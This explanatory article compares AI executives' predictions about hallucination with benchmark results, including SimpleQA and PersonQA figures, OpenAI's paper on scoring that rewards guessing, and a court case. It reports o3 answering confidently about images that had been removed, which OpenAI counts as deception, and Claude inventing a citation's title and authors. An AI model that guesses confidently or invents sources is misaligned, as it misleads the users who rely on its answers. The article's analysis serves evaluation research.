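# What AI company leaders have said about hallucination, and what the measurements show

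## What hallucination means and what AI executives predicted in 2023 and 2024

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. They learn to predict the next word from very large amounts of text, and they build their replies from those predictions. The replies are usually fluent whether or not they are true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes asking a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, who co-wrote the paper. The chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong. When asked for his birthday, it gave three wrong dates.

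Since 2023, the heads of AI companies have commented publicly on how common such errors are and when they will stop. In June 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI gave a rough date for when they would stop. Two years later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that models probably hallucinate less than people do. These remarks are hard to check against measurements because "hallucination rate" has several meanings. One OpenAI model has a rate of 26%, 33% or 54% on the same test, depending on which meaning is used.

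### Recalling facts and summarising documents

A hallucination can be an error about the world, such as a false answer to a question the model has to answer from its training, or an error about a document, such as a summary that departs from the text a user supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the second kind with an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying the agency rejected the vaccine contradicts the article. A summary adding that China started testing a COVID-19 vaccine goes beyond the article, which is an error even though the addition could be true, since China did start such tests in 2020.

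Researchers often use "factuality" for agreement with the world and "faithfulness" for agreement with the supplied text, but the vocabulary is not settled. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) counts failures of either as hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts a narrower proposal, which limits the word to departures from the evidence the model was supposed to use and treats factual error separately. Executives speaking in public tend to use "hallucination" for anything a chatbot makes up.

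A summarisation test gives the model a source document and counts the statements in its summary that the document does not support. In a recall test, the model has to answer without a document, so a low hallucination rate on summarisation is weak evidence of a low rate on recall.

### Three rates from one set of answers

A model that lacks an answer can guess or abstain. Abstaining means saying something like "I don't know" or otherwise declining to name an answer. How often a model abstains has a large effect on its measured hallucination rate, and a test called SimpleQA illustrates this most clearly.

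*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions built at OpenAI, each with a single answer. One example is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). The question writers tried each question on four OpenAI models and kept it only if at least one reply was wrong, so the set is deliberately hard. A second person then answered every question independently, and the team dropped any where the two answers differed. The team estimates that about 3% of the remaining questions are still faulty.

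Another language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer counts as incorrect even if it is hedged. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) gives the example of a question asking which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The right answer is Wout Weghorst, and a reply that names him but adds, with some doubt, that Virgil van Dijk also scored is incorrect.

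OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes SimpleQA results for two small models, o4-mini and its successor gpt-5-thinking-mini, both run without web access. The first three rows are OpenAI's figures, and the last two are calculated from them by division.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers (accuracy) | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong answers (error rate) | 26% | 75% |
| Abstentions | 52% | 1% |
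| Error rate among attempts | about 54% | about 76% |
| Wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate | about 33% | about 99% |

The error rate is the share of all questions that a model answers incorrectly. It was 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 75% for o4-mini.

The error rate among attempts leaves out abstentions, so it is the relevant figure for a user who already has an answer and wants to know how far to trust it. On these hard questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini, the more cautious model, attempted 48 in every 100 and got 26 of those wrong, or 54%. O4-mini attempted 99 and got 75 wrong, or 76%.

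The wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. Gpt-5-thinking-mini gave wrong answers to 26 of 78 such questions, or a third, and o4-mini to 75 of 76. The rate measures a model's tendency to guess, regardless of how much it knows. A model that answered 95 of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the other five would have a rate of 100%.

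o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than the other model, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI argues that hallucination persists partly because most leaderboards rank models by accuracy alone, so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while one that answers "I don't know" earns nothing.

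Wei and colleagues describe a scoring rule without this flaw. It gives one point for a right answer, zero for an abstention and minus *p* points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *q* of being right scores *q* − *p*(1 − *q*) points on average, so answering beats abstaining only when *q* is greater than *p*/(1 + *p*). With no penalty, any guess is worth making. With *p* = 1 the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with *p* = 9 only if it is more than 90% sure. At *p* = 1, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini −51. The choice of *p* is somewhat arbitrary, since it depends on how much harm a wrong answer does in a given use.

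Companies and testers use the phrase "hallucination rate" for different figures. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses it for how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) uses it for the plain error rate, which is 91% on SimpleQA for the smaller model. The GPT-5 system card uses the phrase in two ways in a single section, and both give sound comparisons. For prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on, it means the share of factual claims that contain an error. By that measure, the rate for gpt-5-thinking, the larger GPT-5 reasoning model, was 65% lower than the rate for its predecessor, o3. On SimpleQA, without the web, it means the share of questions answered wrongly, which was 40% for gpt-5-thinking and 46% for o3.

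When the research group Epoch AI runs *SimpleQA Verified*, Google's version of the SimpleQA test, it tells models that "this is a guessing game, not a test" and that there is no penalty for a wrong answer. A model might well abstain far less under that prompt than under a neutral one, so abstention figures are comparable only between runs with the same instructions.

### The forecasts

No executive who made a forecast in 2023 or 2024 named a test or a hallucination rate by which to judge it. Some gave a deadline, and one reportedly gave a threshold.

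| Speaker | Date | Forecast | Threshold | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sundar Pichai, Google | April 2023 and May 2024 | Progress on an unsolved problem | None | None |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | June 2023 | A "much, much better place" | None | December 2024 to June 2025 |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection AI | June 2023 | "Largely eliminated" | Errors 20% of the time, according to Gary Marcus | "By 2025" |
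| Daniela Amodei, Anthropic | August 2023 | Some rate of error will remain | None | None |
| Raza Habib, Humanloop | April 2024 | Solved | None | April 2025 |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | November 2024 | Answers that users "largely trust" | None | "Several years" |

Pichai was the first to speak, and he was cautious. CBS broadcast his *60 Minutes* interview on Sunday 16 April 2023, the day before Fortune (2023) covered it. Google had just released its chatbot Bard. A Google executive had asked Bard about inflation and received an essay recommending five books, and the programme's staff found that none of them existed. According to the CBS News transcript, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, Pichai said that all models had this problem and that nobody in the field had solved it yet. He was asked whether it could be solved and answered, "It's a matter of intense debate. I think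 we'll make progress."

Altman was more definite when he spoke at the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology in New Delhi during a world tour, on 8 June 2023 according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (Kumar, 2023). *Tech experts are starting to doubt…* (O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press story, gives the fullest account of the exchange. Ganesh Bagler, a professor at the institute who uses AI to invent recipes, told Altman that hallucinations in ChatGPT might be acceptable but were a serious problem in a recipe. Altman replied that he expected to get the problem to "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years", and added, "But at that point we won't still talk about these." He also said there was a balance between creativity and perfect accuracy, and that the model would have to learn which the user wanted.

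Counting from June 2023, the window runs from December 2024 to June 2025. Almost any improvement could count as the "much, much better place" Altman predicted. His claim that people would no longer be talking about hallucinations is far bolder, and an observer can check it without a benchmark. *"We Will Fix the Hallucination Problem," Says Sam Altman* (Basheer, 2023) gives another version of the forecast, quoting him as saying "We will fix the hallucination problem; may take a year or two." That would be a promise of a complete fix, possibly by June 2024. It reads like a compressed paraphrase, and the Associated Press version is the better one to hold him to because it includes the question and his qualifications.

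At the same event, Altman said that he probably trusted the answers from ChatGPT "the least of anybody on Earth". O'Brien reports that the audience laughed, and the remark made headlines, including Das (2023) in *Keep Your Powder Dry*. It does not contradict the forecast, which was about the successors to the June 2023 product he was describing.

In the same month, Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of the start-up Inflection AI, posted on X that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Crovitz quotes the post and the replies to it in *AI gets accurate*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, replied, "Bet?" Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, wrote that he had already offered to bet Suleyman $25,000 and had heard nothing back. Marcus later added that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" to mean that a model "still goofs 20% of the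 time". That definition comes from Marcus, who was arguing against Suleyman at the time. The deadline is also ambiguous, since "by 2025" can mean the start or the end of the year.

Even taken at face value, Suleyman's reported 20% threshold is hard to apply without knowing what it is a percentage of. When Wei and colleagues ran Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from March 2024, on SimpleQA, it answered 5.1% of questions correctly and 19.6% incorrectly, and abstained on the other 75.3%. Its error rate was just under the threshold as a share of all questions, but about 79% as a share of the questions it attempted. By the first measure, Haiku had "largely eliminated" hallucination within nine months of the forecast, but by the second it was nowhere near. SimpleQA is much harder than everyday use, and Suleyman may have had ordinary conversations in mind, but testing that forecast would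 require a sample of ordinary conversations and a rule for marking them.

Marcus tells a similar story about Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, in The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025). He says Hoffman offered in 2023 to bet any sum that hallucinations would be gone in three months, but declined when Marcus proposed $100,000. Marcus was recalling this two years later, so it deserves less weight than the forecasts recorded in a transcript or post.

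Daniela Amodei, the president and a co-founder of Anthropic, gave no timetable when O'Brien quoted her on 1 August 2023. She did not think there was "any model today that doesn't suffer from some hallucination", because models work by predicting the next word and will get that wrong at "some rate". Of all the executives, she came closest to describing hallucination as a rate that can fall without reaching zero, though she gave no figure. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, had written in July that he was optimistic that models could learn "over time" to tell fact from fiction. The linguist Emily Bender said in O'Brien's story that the problem cannot be fixed.

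Raza Habib, who ran the London start-up Humanloop, also expected a quick solution. On a panel at a Fortune conference on 16 April 2024, he was pressed on how long it would take and answered, "Within a year." Unlike the others who gave dates, he offered a technical argument. Developers first train a model on text and later adjust it to human preferences. Habib said that before the adjustment the model is surprisingly well calibrated, meaning that its confidence in an answer matches the chance that the answer is right. He said that training on preferences then undoes this. In his view, the knowledge a model needs to decide when to abstain is therefore "kind of there already", and developers only have to preserve it.

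Evidence from later that year partly fits his diagnosis. When Wei and colleagues asked finished models to state their confidence as a percentage, answers given with higher confidence were more accurate, so some of the signal survives training, but the models were consistently overconfident. Habib was optimistic about how quickly the rest could be restored, but he gave no evidence. He also doubted that a complete solution was necessary, because people already cope with search engines that return a list of links instead of an answer, and he wanted models that could propose "weird and novel" ideas to be filtered later.

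Thirteen months after *60 Minutes*, Pichai still described hallucination as an unsolved problem in *Google's Sundar Pichai on AI-powered search and the future of the web* (2024), a Decoder podcast episode of 20 May. Futurism quotes him calling it an "inherent feature" of language models, and 80 Level's *Google's CEO Doesn't Know When Its AI Will Stop Hallucinating* quotes him as saying, "It's what makes these models very creative." Altman had spoken in New Delhi of the same balance between creativity and accuracy. If users want a model to invent things some of the time, a forecast has to specify when it should not, because "solved" cannot simply mean that the model never makes anything up.

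Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, gave the longest timeline of the executives who offered one. In November 2024, a month before the earliest date in Altman's prediction, he told an audience at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology that users still had to decide for themselves whether an answer was hallucinated or sensible. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says solving AI hallucination problems is 'several years away'* reports that he wanted to reach the point where "the answer that you get, you largely trust", and thought the industry was "several years away" from it. In the meantime, he said, "we have to keep increasing our computation", which would benefit Nvidia as a seller of chips. His standard is users' trust, which can change even if the error rate does not, and "several years" has no fixed end date.

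## Measurements and statements in 2025, when the predictions fell due

The two years in Altman's prediction ended in June 2025. In April, OpenAI had released two models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini, and on its own tests both gave false answers more often than the earlier o1. All three are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they reply. OpenAI says training them to do this teaches them to recognise their mistakes.

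### Why o3 did worse than o1

The figures come from OpenAI's (2025) system card, a report on safety and testing published with the models on 16 April. Its two recall tests are SimpleQA and PersonQA, a set of questions about people with answers drawn from publicly available facts. OpenAI gives an accuracy and a "hallucination rate" for each test. On SimpleQA the two figures for o3 add up to 100%, so the hallucination rate appears to be the share of all questions answered wrongly. The other rows below are calculated from these two figures, assuming that every reply that was neither right nor wrong was an abstention.

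| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PersonQA** | | | |
| Right answers | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Error rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Abstentions | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Error rate among attempts | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| Wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate | 30% | 80% | 75% |
| **SimpleQA** | | | |
| Right answers | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| Error rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |
| Abstentions | 9% | 0% | 1% |

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly because small models know less about the world. It said o3 "tends to make more claims overall", so it gets more right and more wrong. The PersonQA figures fit this explanation. Out of 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1, and gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. Its higher error rate among attempts fits too, since the questions o1 skipped were presumably harder. Under the penalty rule from Wei and colleagues, o3 is the better model if the penalty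 for a wrong answer is less than about 0.7 of a point, and o1 is better if it is more. None of this explains why o3 was so much more willing to answer, and OpenAI wrote that finding the cause needed more research.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, found the doubling on PersonQA interesting but was not sure it deserved dozens of headlines. He noted that OpenAI had shared no further details of the test, so outsiders cannot tell how hard its questions are. The table he quoted five days after the release had no SimpleQA rows. OpenAI seems to have added those rows later, and they show a much smaller gap between o1 and o3.

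OpenAI's card describes both tests as evaluations that "aim to elicit hallucinations", so o3's 51% error rate on SimpleQA does not mean that half of what it tells users in ordinary use is false.

### Much lower rates on summaries

In summarisation tests from the same month, all three models had hallucination rates below 10%. Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, gives each model 1,000 short texts, mostly news stories, and asks for a summary of each that uses only the facts in the text. A second model, trained to detect hallucinations, passes or fails each summary. The published rate is the share of summaries that fail, counting only the 831 texts that every model summarised. In the 29 April 2025 edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023), the rate was 2.4% for o1, 4.6% for o4-mini and 6.8% for o3. The lowest rate was 0.7%, for Google's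 Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Both sets of figures can be right, because a model that summarises a news story has everything it needs in front of it.

The April results cast doubt on Vectara's view that its rate is a good guide to how truthful a model is overall. On PersonQA o4-mini did worse than o3, but on summaries it did better. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a far weaker model, had a rate of 1.9%, well below o3's. The results also complicate OpenAI's explanation, because o3 failed nearly three times as often as o1 on summaries too, and the small difference in average length, 78 words to o1's 73, can hardly explain that.

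A measured hallucination rate depends at least as much on the documents as on the model. GPT-5 scored 1.4% on this leaderboard in August 2025, according to TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did*. Its predecessor GPT-4o scored 1.49%, a difference of about one summary in 831. Vectara later built a harder test from more than 7,700 articles, some very long, on subjects such as law, medicine and technology, and tightened the instructions. GPT-5's rate on the new test was above 10%, and the best model's was 3.3%.

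### What OpenAI claimed for GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the model's responses were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's and, with reasoning switched on, about 80% less likely than o3's. Both comparisons used anonymised prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web search enabled. OpenAI's chart of the results, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gives the rates behind the percentages. In the table, gpt-5-main is the version that answers without extended reasoning.

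| | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o | gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a major false claim | 11.6% | 20.6% | 4.8% | 22.0% |
| Claims that are false | 9.6% | 12.9% | 4.5% | 12.7% |
| Correct claims per response | 5.9 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 7.7 |

The launch post describes the drops of about 45% and 80% as drops in responses with "a factual error", but they match the row for *major* errors. If the averages in the chart can be combined, gpt-5-thinking makes roughly one false claim, major or minor, for every three responses, while o3 makes a little over one per response. The improvement is therefore large whether or not minor errors are counted. Both GPT-5 models also made slightly fewer correct claims than the models they replaced, but the difference is too small to explain the fall in errors.

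The grader was a language model with web access. When OpenAI had people check the same claims, they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader had usually caught a real error that the people missed. That is somewhat reassuring, but disagreement on a quarter of the claims still leaves real doubt about the exact rates.

OpenAI also ran two public sets of open-ended prompts. LongFact's prompts call for detailed answers about objects and concepts, and FActScore's call for biographies. With browsing on, gpt-5-thinking hallucinated in 0.7% to 1.0% of its claims and o3 in 4.5% to 5.7%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The system card also reports a more than fivefold reduction with browsing off.

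The gains were much smaller on short, hard questions without the web. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking's error rate was only six points below o3's. OpenAI's April card had put o3's rate five points higher than its August card did, a gap almost as large as that improvement. Among models without reasoning, the rate fell from 52% for GPT-4o to 47% for gpt-5-main, but OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives 52% for an October version of GPT-5, the same as GPT-4o. On citations, Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do* cites the researcher Asai, who found that GPT-5 without internet access got 39% wrong, with half as many fabricated or muddled as GPT-4o.

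One of the biggest improvements was on questions that could not be answered. OpenAI removed the images from a test that asks questions about images. The older o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. OpenAI counts this as deception, though a confident answer about a missing image fits the definition of a hallucination equally well.

### From "don't trust that much" to "fully solved"

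In June 2025, between the releases of o3 and GPT-5, Altman appeared on the first episode of OpenAI's podcast with the writer Andrew Mayne. NDTV's *Don't Trust That Much* quotes him as finding people's high degree of trust in ChatGPT "interesting because, like, AI hallucinates" and adding, "It should be the tech that you don't trust that much." Barchart's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Shocked…* (2025) covered the episode on 22 June, two years after his June 2023 forecast in New Delhi.

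In a September interview, he told Tucker Carlson that models "now hallucinate a little bit" and that the problem would be "fully solved". "A little bit" fairly describes gpt-5-thinking with web search, which made a major error in about one response in 21, but it poorly describes the same model answering SimpleQA from memory.

"Fully solved" is harder to reconcile with his own company's announcement that month of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, in which OpenAI called the problem "stubbornly hard to fully solve". The paper, by three OpenAI researchers and one from Georgia Tech, traces hallucination to both main stages of training.

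In the first stage of training, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text with no labels marking statements true or false. A large model rarely makes spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't follow any. OpenAI's proof uses the model as a sorter that labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. For a birthday the model has never seen, the sorter cannot distinguish the true date from the 364 false ones, so it does little better than chance. The paper proves that a model generates errors at least about twice as often as this sorter makes mistakes.

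The result sets a minimum hallucination rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. The minimum depends on facts that appear once because their share is a good estimate of how much the text leaves out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

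The floor applies to models that are well calibrated in a weak sense, as pretrained models tend to be. Habib had hoped in 2024 that this early calibration would provide the fix for hallucination. The paper reprints a chart showing that GPT-4's confidence was close to its accuracy before reinforcement learning and further from it afterwards, which supports his diagnosis. But calibration only gives a model the information it needs to abstain, and later training still has to make the model use that information.

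### Why guessing pays

According to OpenAI, later training mostly has the opposite effect, because tests scored on accuracy alone reward guessing. On such tests, a model that never hallucinated and always admitted uncertainty would rank below an otherwise identical one that guessed whenever it was unsure. OpenAI's researchers looked at ten popular tests and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. Developers who tune their models to score well on such tests are therefore rewarding guesses, which may partly explain why o3 answered questions that o1 had skipped.

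The paper's remedy is the penalty rule from Wei and colleagues, with a confidence threshold, *t*, stated in each question's instructions. A right answer still earns 1 point and an abstention 0, but a wrong answer now loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with probability *q* of being right then scores, on average,

*q* − 3(1 − *q*) = 4*q* − 3,

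which is above zero only when *q* is greater than 0.75. A model that is 90% sure gains 0.6 of a point on average by answering, and one that is 60% sure loses 0.6. (The paper prints the penalty for *t* = 0.75 as 2, but that is a slip. A penalty of 2 gives a threshold of two thirds.)

Deducting 3 points for each wrong answer in the existing PersonQA results gives o1 a score of −1 per 100 questions and o3 a score of −40, although o3 has the higher accuracy. This is unfair to both models because their instructions didn't mention the penalty. The paper therefore recommends stating the threshold in the instructions. It also recommends building the rule into the main tests that developers compete on, because a separate hallucination test will have little influence if every other test still rewards guessing.

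### Bender's objection

The linguist Emily Bender had told O'Brien in 2023 that hallucination "isn't fixable" because it comes from "the mismatch between the technology and the proposed use cases". In her view, language models only ever make things up, and when the result is correct, "that is by chance". She also predicted that the errors left after tuning would be harder to notice because they would concern more obscure matters.

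OpenAI's paper argues that hallucination is not inevitable, because a system that combined a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. The paper also gives little weight to the fact that models produce one word at a time, since human speakers do too.

The counterexample shows that hallucination is avoidable in principle, but almost nobody would want to use such a machine. The paper cites theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output. Bender's word "chance" is also too strong. An error rate of about 1% on biographies is too low to be luck, and Wei and colleagues found that models are more accurate when they state more confidence. Her prediction about obscure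 errors has held up better, and is close to what the paper derives for facts that appear only once in the training text.

A model that can abstain doesn't always do so when it should. OpenAI reports that on AbstentionBench, which includes ambiguous and unanswerable questions, gpt-5-thinking abstained in 53% of the cases where it should have, up from 44% for o3. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking abstained on only 5% of questions and got 40% wrong.

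A model that followed the scoring rule perfectly would still make errors. At *t* = 0.75, it would answer questions on which it was 76% sure and get about a quarter of those wrong. Eliminating errors would require raising *t* to 1, where the penalty is infinite and the model answers only when it is certain. OpenAI accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are impossible to answer. The paper therefore supports only a weaker version of Altman's promise, in which models learn to say when they are unsure and users accept hearing it more often.

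### How the forecasts did

Altman made two claims in June 2023, with very different results. The first was that hallucinations would be in a "much, much better place" within a year and a half or two years. On Vectara's summarization test, this came true for OpenAI's competitors. Google's hallucination rate fell from 14.1% with PaLM 2, a 2023 model, to 0.7% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Anthropic's fell from 17.4% with Claude 2 to 4.4% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI started much lower, at 1.8% with GPT-4, and by April 2025 its newer models ranged from 0.8% for o3-mini to 6.8% for o3. Its clearest improvement was GPT-5, which came out two months after the two years ended. Altman had added "something like that" to his dates, so the first claim can be counted as loosely correct.

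His second claim, that by then "we won't still talk about these", was wrong. He was still talking about hallucinations in June 2025, and in September his company published a paper on why they persist.

Suleyman forecast that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025." Whether he was right depends almost entirely on the measure. The table applies the 20% allowance that Marcus attributes to Suleyman.

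| Measure | Model | Rate | Within 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed summaries of short texts | o3 | 6.8% | Yes |
| Responses with a major error, web search on | gpt-5-thinking | 4.8% | Yes |
| Responses with a major error, web search on | GPT-4o | 20.6% | Just over |
| Error rate, PersonQA | o1 | 16% | Yes |
| Error rate, PersonQA | o3 | 33% | No |
| Error rate, SimpleQA without web | gpt-5-thinking | 40% | No |
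| Error rate among attempts, SimpleQA without web | gpt-5-thinking | about 42% | No |
| Wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate, SimpleQA without web | gpt-5-thinking | about 89% | No |

Allowing a 20% error rate makes the prediction too easy to meet on summaries, since even Claude 2 was under 20% in 2023. The fairest measure for Suleyman is probably the one based on real ChatGPT prompts. By that measure, he was right if "by 2025" meant the end of the year and the user had GPT-5. If he meant the start of the year, he was narrowly wrong, because GPT-4o was just over 20%. For hard questions answered from memory, he was wrong by either date. Without the 20% allowance, "largely eliminated" would be an exaggeration even for GPT-5, because at best one in 21 of its responses had a major error.

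Habib's "within a year" deadline passed in April 2025, the month OpenAI reported that o3's error rate on PersonQA was twice o1's. His prediction was wrong. The most modest predictions were correct: Pichai had expected progress on an unsolved problem, and Daniela Amodei had expected some errors to remain. Huang's "several years", counted from November 2024, had not yet passed.

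## Amodei's claim that models hallucinate less than humans

On 22 May 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared current models with people, whereas the forecasts of 2023 and 2024 had compared future models with current ones. A TechCrunch reporter had asked him about hallucination at a press briefing during Code with Claude, Anthropic's first developer event, in San Francisco. Gülen (2025), in *AI might be hallucinating less than humans do*, quotes him as answering that "it really depends how you measure it". Madhyamam Online's *AI hallucinates less than humans despite persistent challenges* reports that he then said he suspected that models "probably hallucinate less than humans, but they hallucinate in more surprising ways".

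Coverage soon dropped Amodei's hedges. Gülen's own article opens by saying that Amodei "stated that current AI models hallucinate at a lower rate than humans do".

Amodei argued that hallucination is not an obstacle to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people. He had written in 2024 that AGI could arrive as early as 2026. At the briefing he said that people in politics and the media also make mistakes, and argued that a model's mistakes therefore do not show that it lacks intelligence. He conceded that it is a problem that models present false information so confidently.

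The press accounts of the briefing mention no data supporting the comparison. Zeff (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Claims AI Models Hallucinate Less Than Humans*, notes that the claim is hard to verify because most hallucination tests compare models with one another, not with people.

Amodei's argument about AGI does not depend on models hallucinating less than humans. If people hallucinate at all and still count as intelligent, hallucination alone cannot rule out human-level intelligence. The second half of his remark, that models hallucinate in more surprising ways, is more of a problem for him. Colleagues learn where a person is likely to make mistakes and check those places, which is harder to do with errors they don't expect.

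Zeff contrasts Amodei with Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, and presents Hassabis as seeing hallucination and factual errors as serious limitations. Hassabis had spoken two days earlier in an interview at Google's developer conference, published as Kantrowitz (2025), *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics*. He said that anyone could find an obvious flaw in a chatbot within minutes, such as a high-school maths problem it fails to solve or a basic game it can't play. He thought a system should count as AGI only if a team of experts would need a couple of months to find such a flaw.

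Hassabis and Amodei could both be right, because Hassabis was asking for consistency and Amodei was talking about an average. A model could make fewer false statements than people overall and still fail at something any teenager can manage.

### The false citation in Anthropic's own court case

A week before the briefing, a lawyer for Anthropic apologised to a federal court in California for an error Claude had made. Music publishers were suing the company for using song lyrics to train Claude. Olivia Chen, an Anthropic data scientist, had submitted expert testimony that cited an article in *The American Statistician*, and the publishers told the court that no such article existed.

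Dukanovic (2025), in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*, explained that the article was real. A colleague at her law firm, Latham & Watkins, had found it with a Google search, and it supported Chen's opinion on the margin of error to use for sampling. Dukanovic then gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted legal citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors. The article, whose title begins "Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events", is by Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke. The footnote, reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s attorney from Latham* (2025), cites it as "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data" by Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel.

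Claude's formatting also introduced two smaller errors. It changed the title of another source from "Computing Necessary Sample Size" to "Sample Size Estimation", and it added the word "Lower" to a company's name.

The judge, Susan van Keulen, called the matter "a very serious and grave issue", according to *Lawyer admits ‘embarrassing’ mistake after Anthropic’s Claude made up a source* (Dyos, 2025). She said there was "a world of a difference" between a missed citation and an AI hallucination. She refused the publishers' request to question Chen but later struck part of Chen's declaration because of the citation, according to Libertarian Guide's *Judge Strikes Part of Anthropic (Claude.AI) Expert’s Declaration*.

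This case illustrates both halves of Amodei's remark, though a single case can't show how often people or models make errors. The lawyers who checked the citation clicked on the link, reviewed the article and corrected the volume and page numbers, but did not notice that the title and authors were wrong, which is an ordinary human lapse. Claude's error was stranger, because a person copying a reference might misspell an author's name but would be unlikely to replace the title and both authors with plausible alternatives.

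### The report that he repeated the claim in Paris

Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) makes Amodei's claim sound much better supported than it was. The article, dated 26 May, says he also made the claim at VivaTech 2025, a technology fair in Paris, where he cited tests in which Claude models answered factual quizzes more accurately than people. It lists Claude 3.5 among the models that had beaten people in internal tests.

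He cannot have said this at VivaTech 2025, because the fair had not yet taken place. The organisers' press release, VivaTech (2025), gives the dates as 11 to 14 June and lists Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, among the speakers, but does not mention Amodei. On 30 May, *VivaTech returns to Paris* (2025), a sponsored notice on Tech.eu, was still advertising passes.

Amodei may have said something similar elsewhere, and Business Today may have named the wrong event. But the article doesn't identify the tests, describe the questions, or give a score or the number of participants. Without an original source, the quiz results are unsupported, as is the remark the article attributes to him at VivaTech, that people "confidently" say wrong things "a lot".

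### Which measure, and which humans

Amodei was right that whether models hallucinate less than humans depends on how one measures hallucination. In an invented example, a person and a model are each asked the same 100 obscure questions.

| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 40 |
| Abstentions | 80 | 10 |
| Error rate | 10% | 40% |
| Error rate among attempts | 50% | about 44% |
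| Wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate | about 11% | 80% |

The person answers a much lower share of all questions wrongly (10%, against 40% for the model), because people faced with obscure questions mostly say they don't know. Among attempted questions, the model has a slightly lower error rate (44%, against 50% for the person). The same set of answers could therefore be cited to refute Amodei, using the first comparison, or to support him, using the second.

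Under the penalty rule from Wei and colleagues, which deducts *p* points for each wrong answer, the person scores 10 − 10*p* and the model scores 50 − 40*p*. The scores are equal when *p* is 4/3, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 57%. The person is more useful to somebody who needs to be surer than that before accepting an answer, and the model is more useful otherwise.

The result also depends on whom the model is compared with. On specialist questions, an expert with time and a library is harder to beat than a layman working from memory. It seems fairest to give the model and the person the same resources, such as web search. When someone is deciding whether to use a model, though, the relevant comparison is with whoever would otherwise do the work, such as a junior lawyer or a family doctor. A few studies have used such people as a baseline, but none measures exactly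 what Amodei was talking about.

### Lawyers answering research questions

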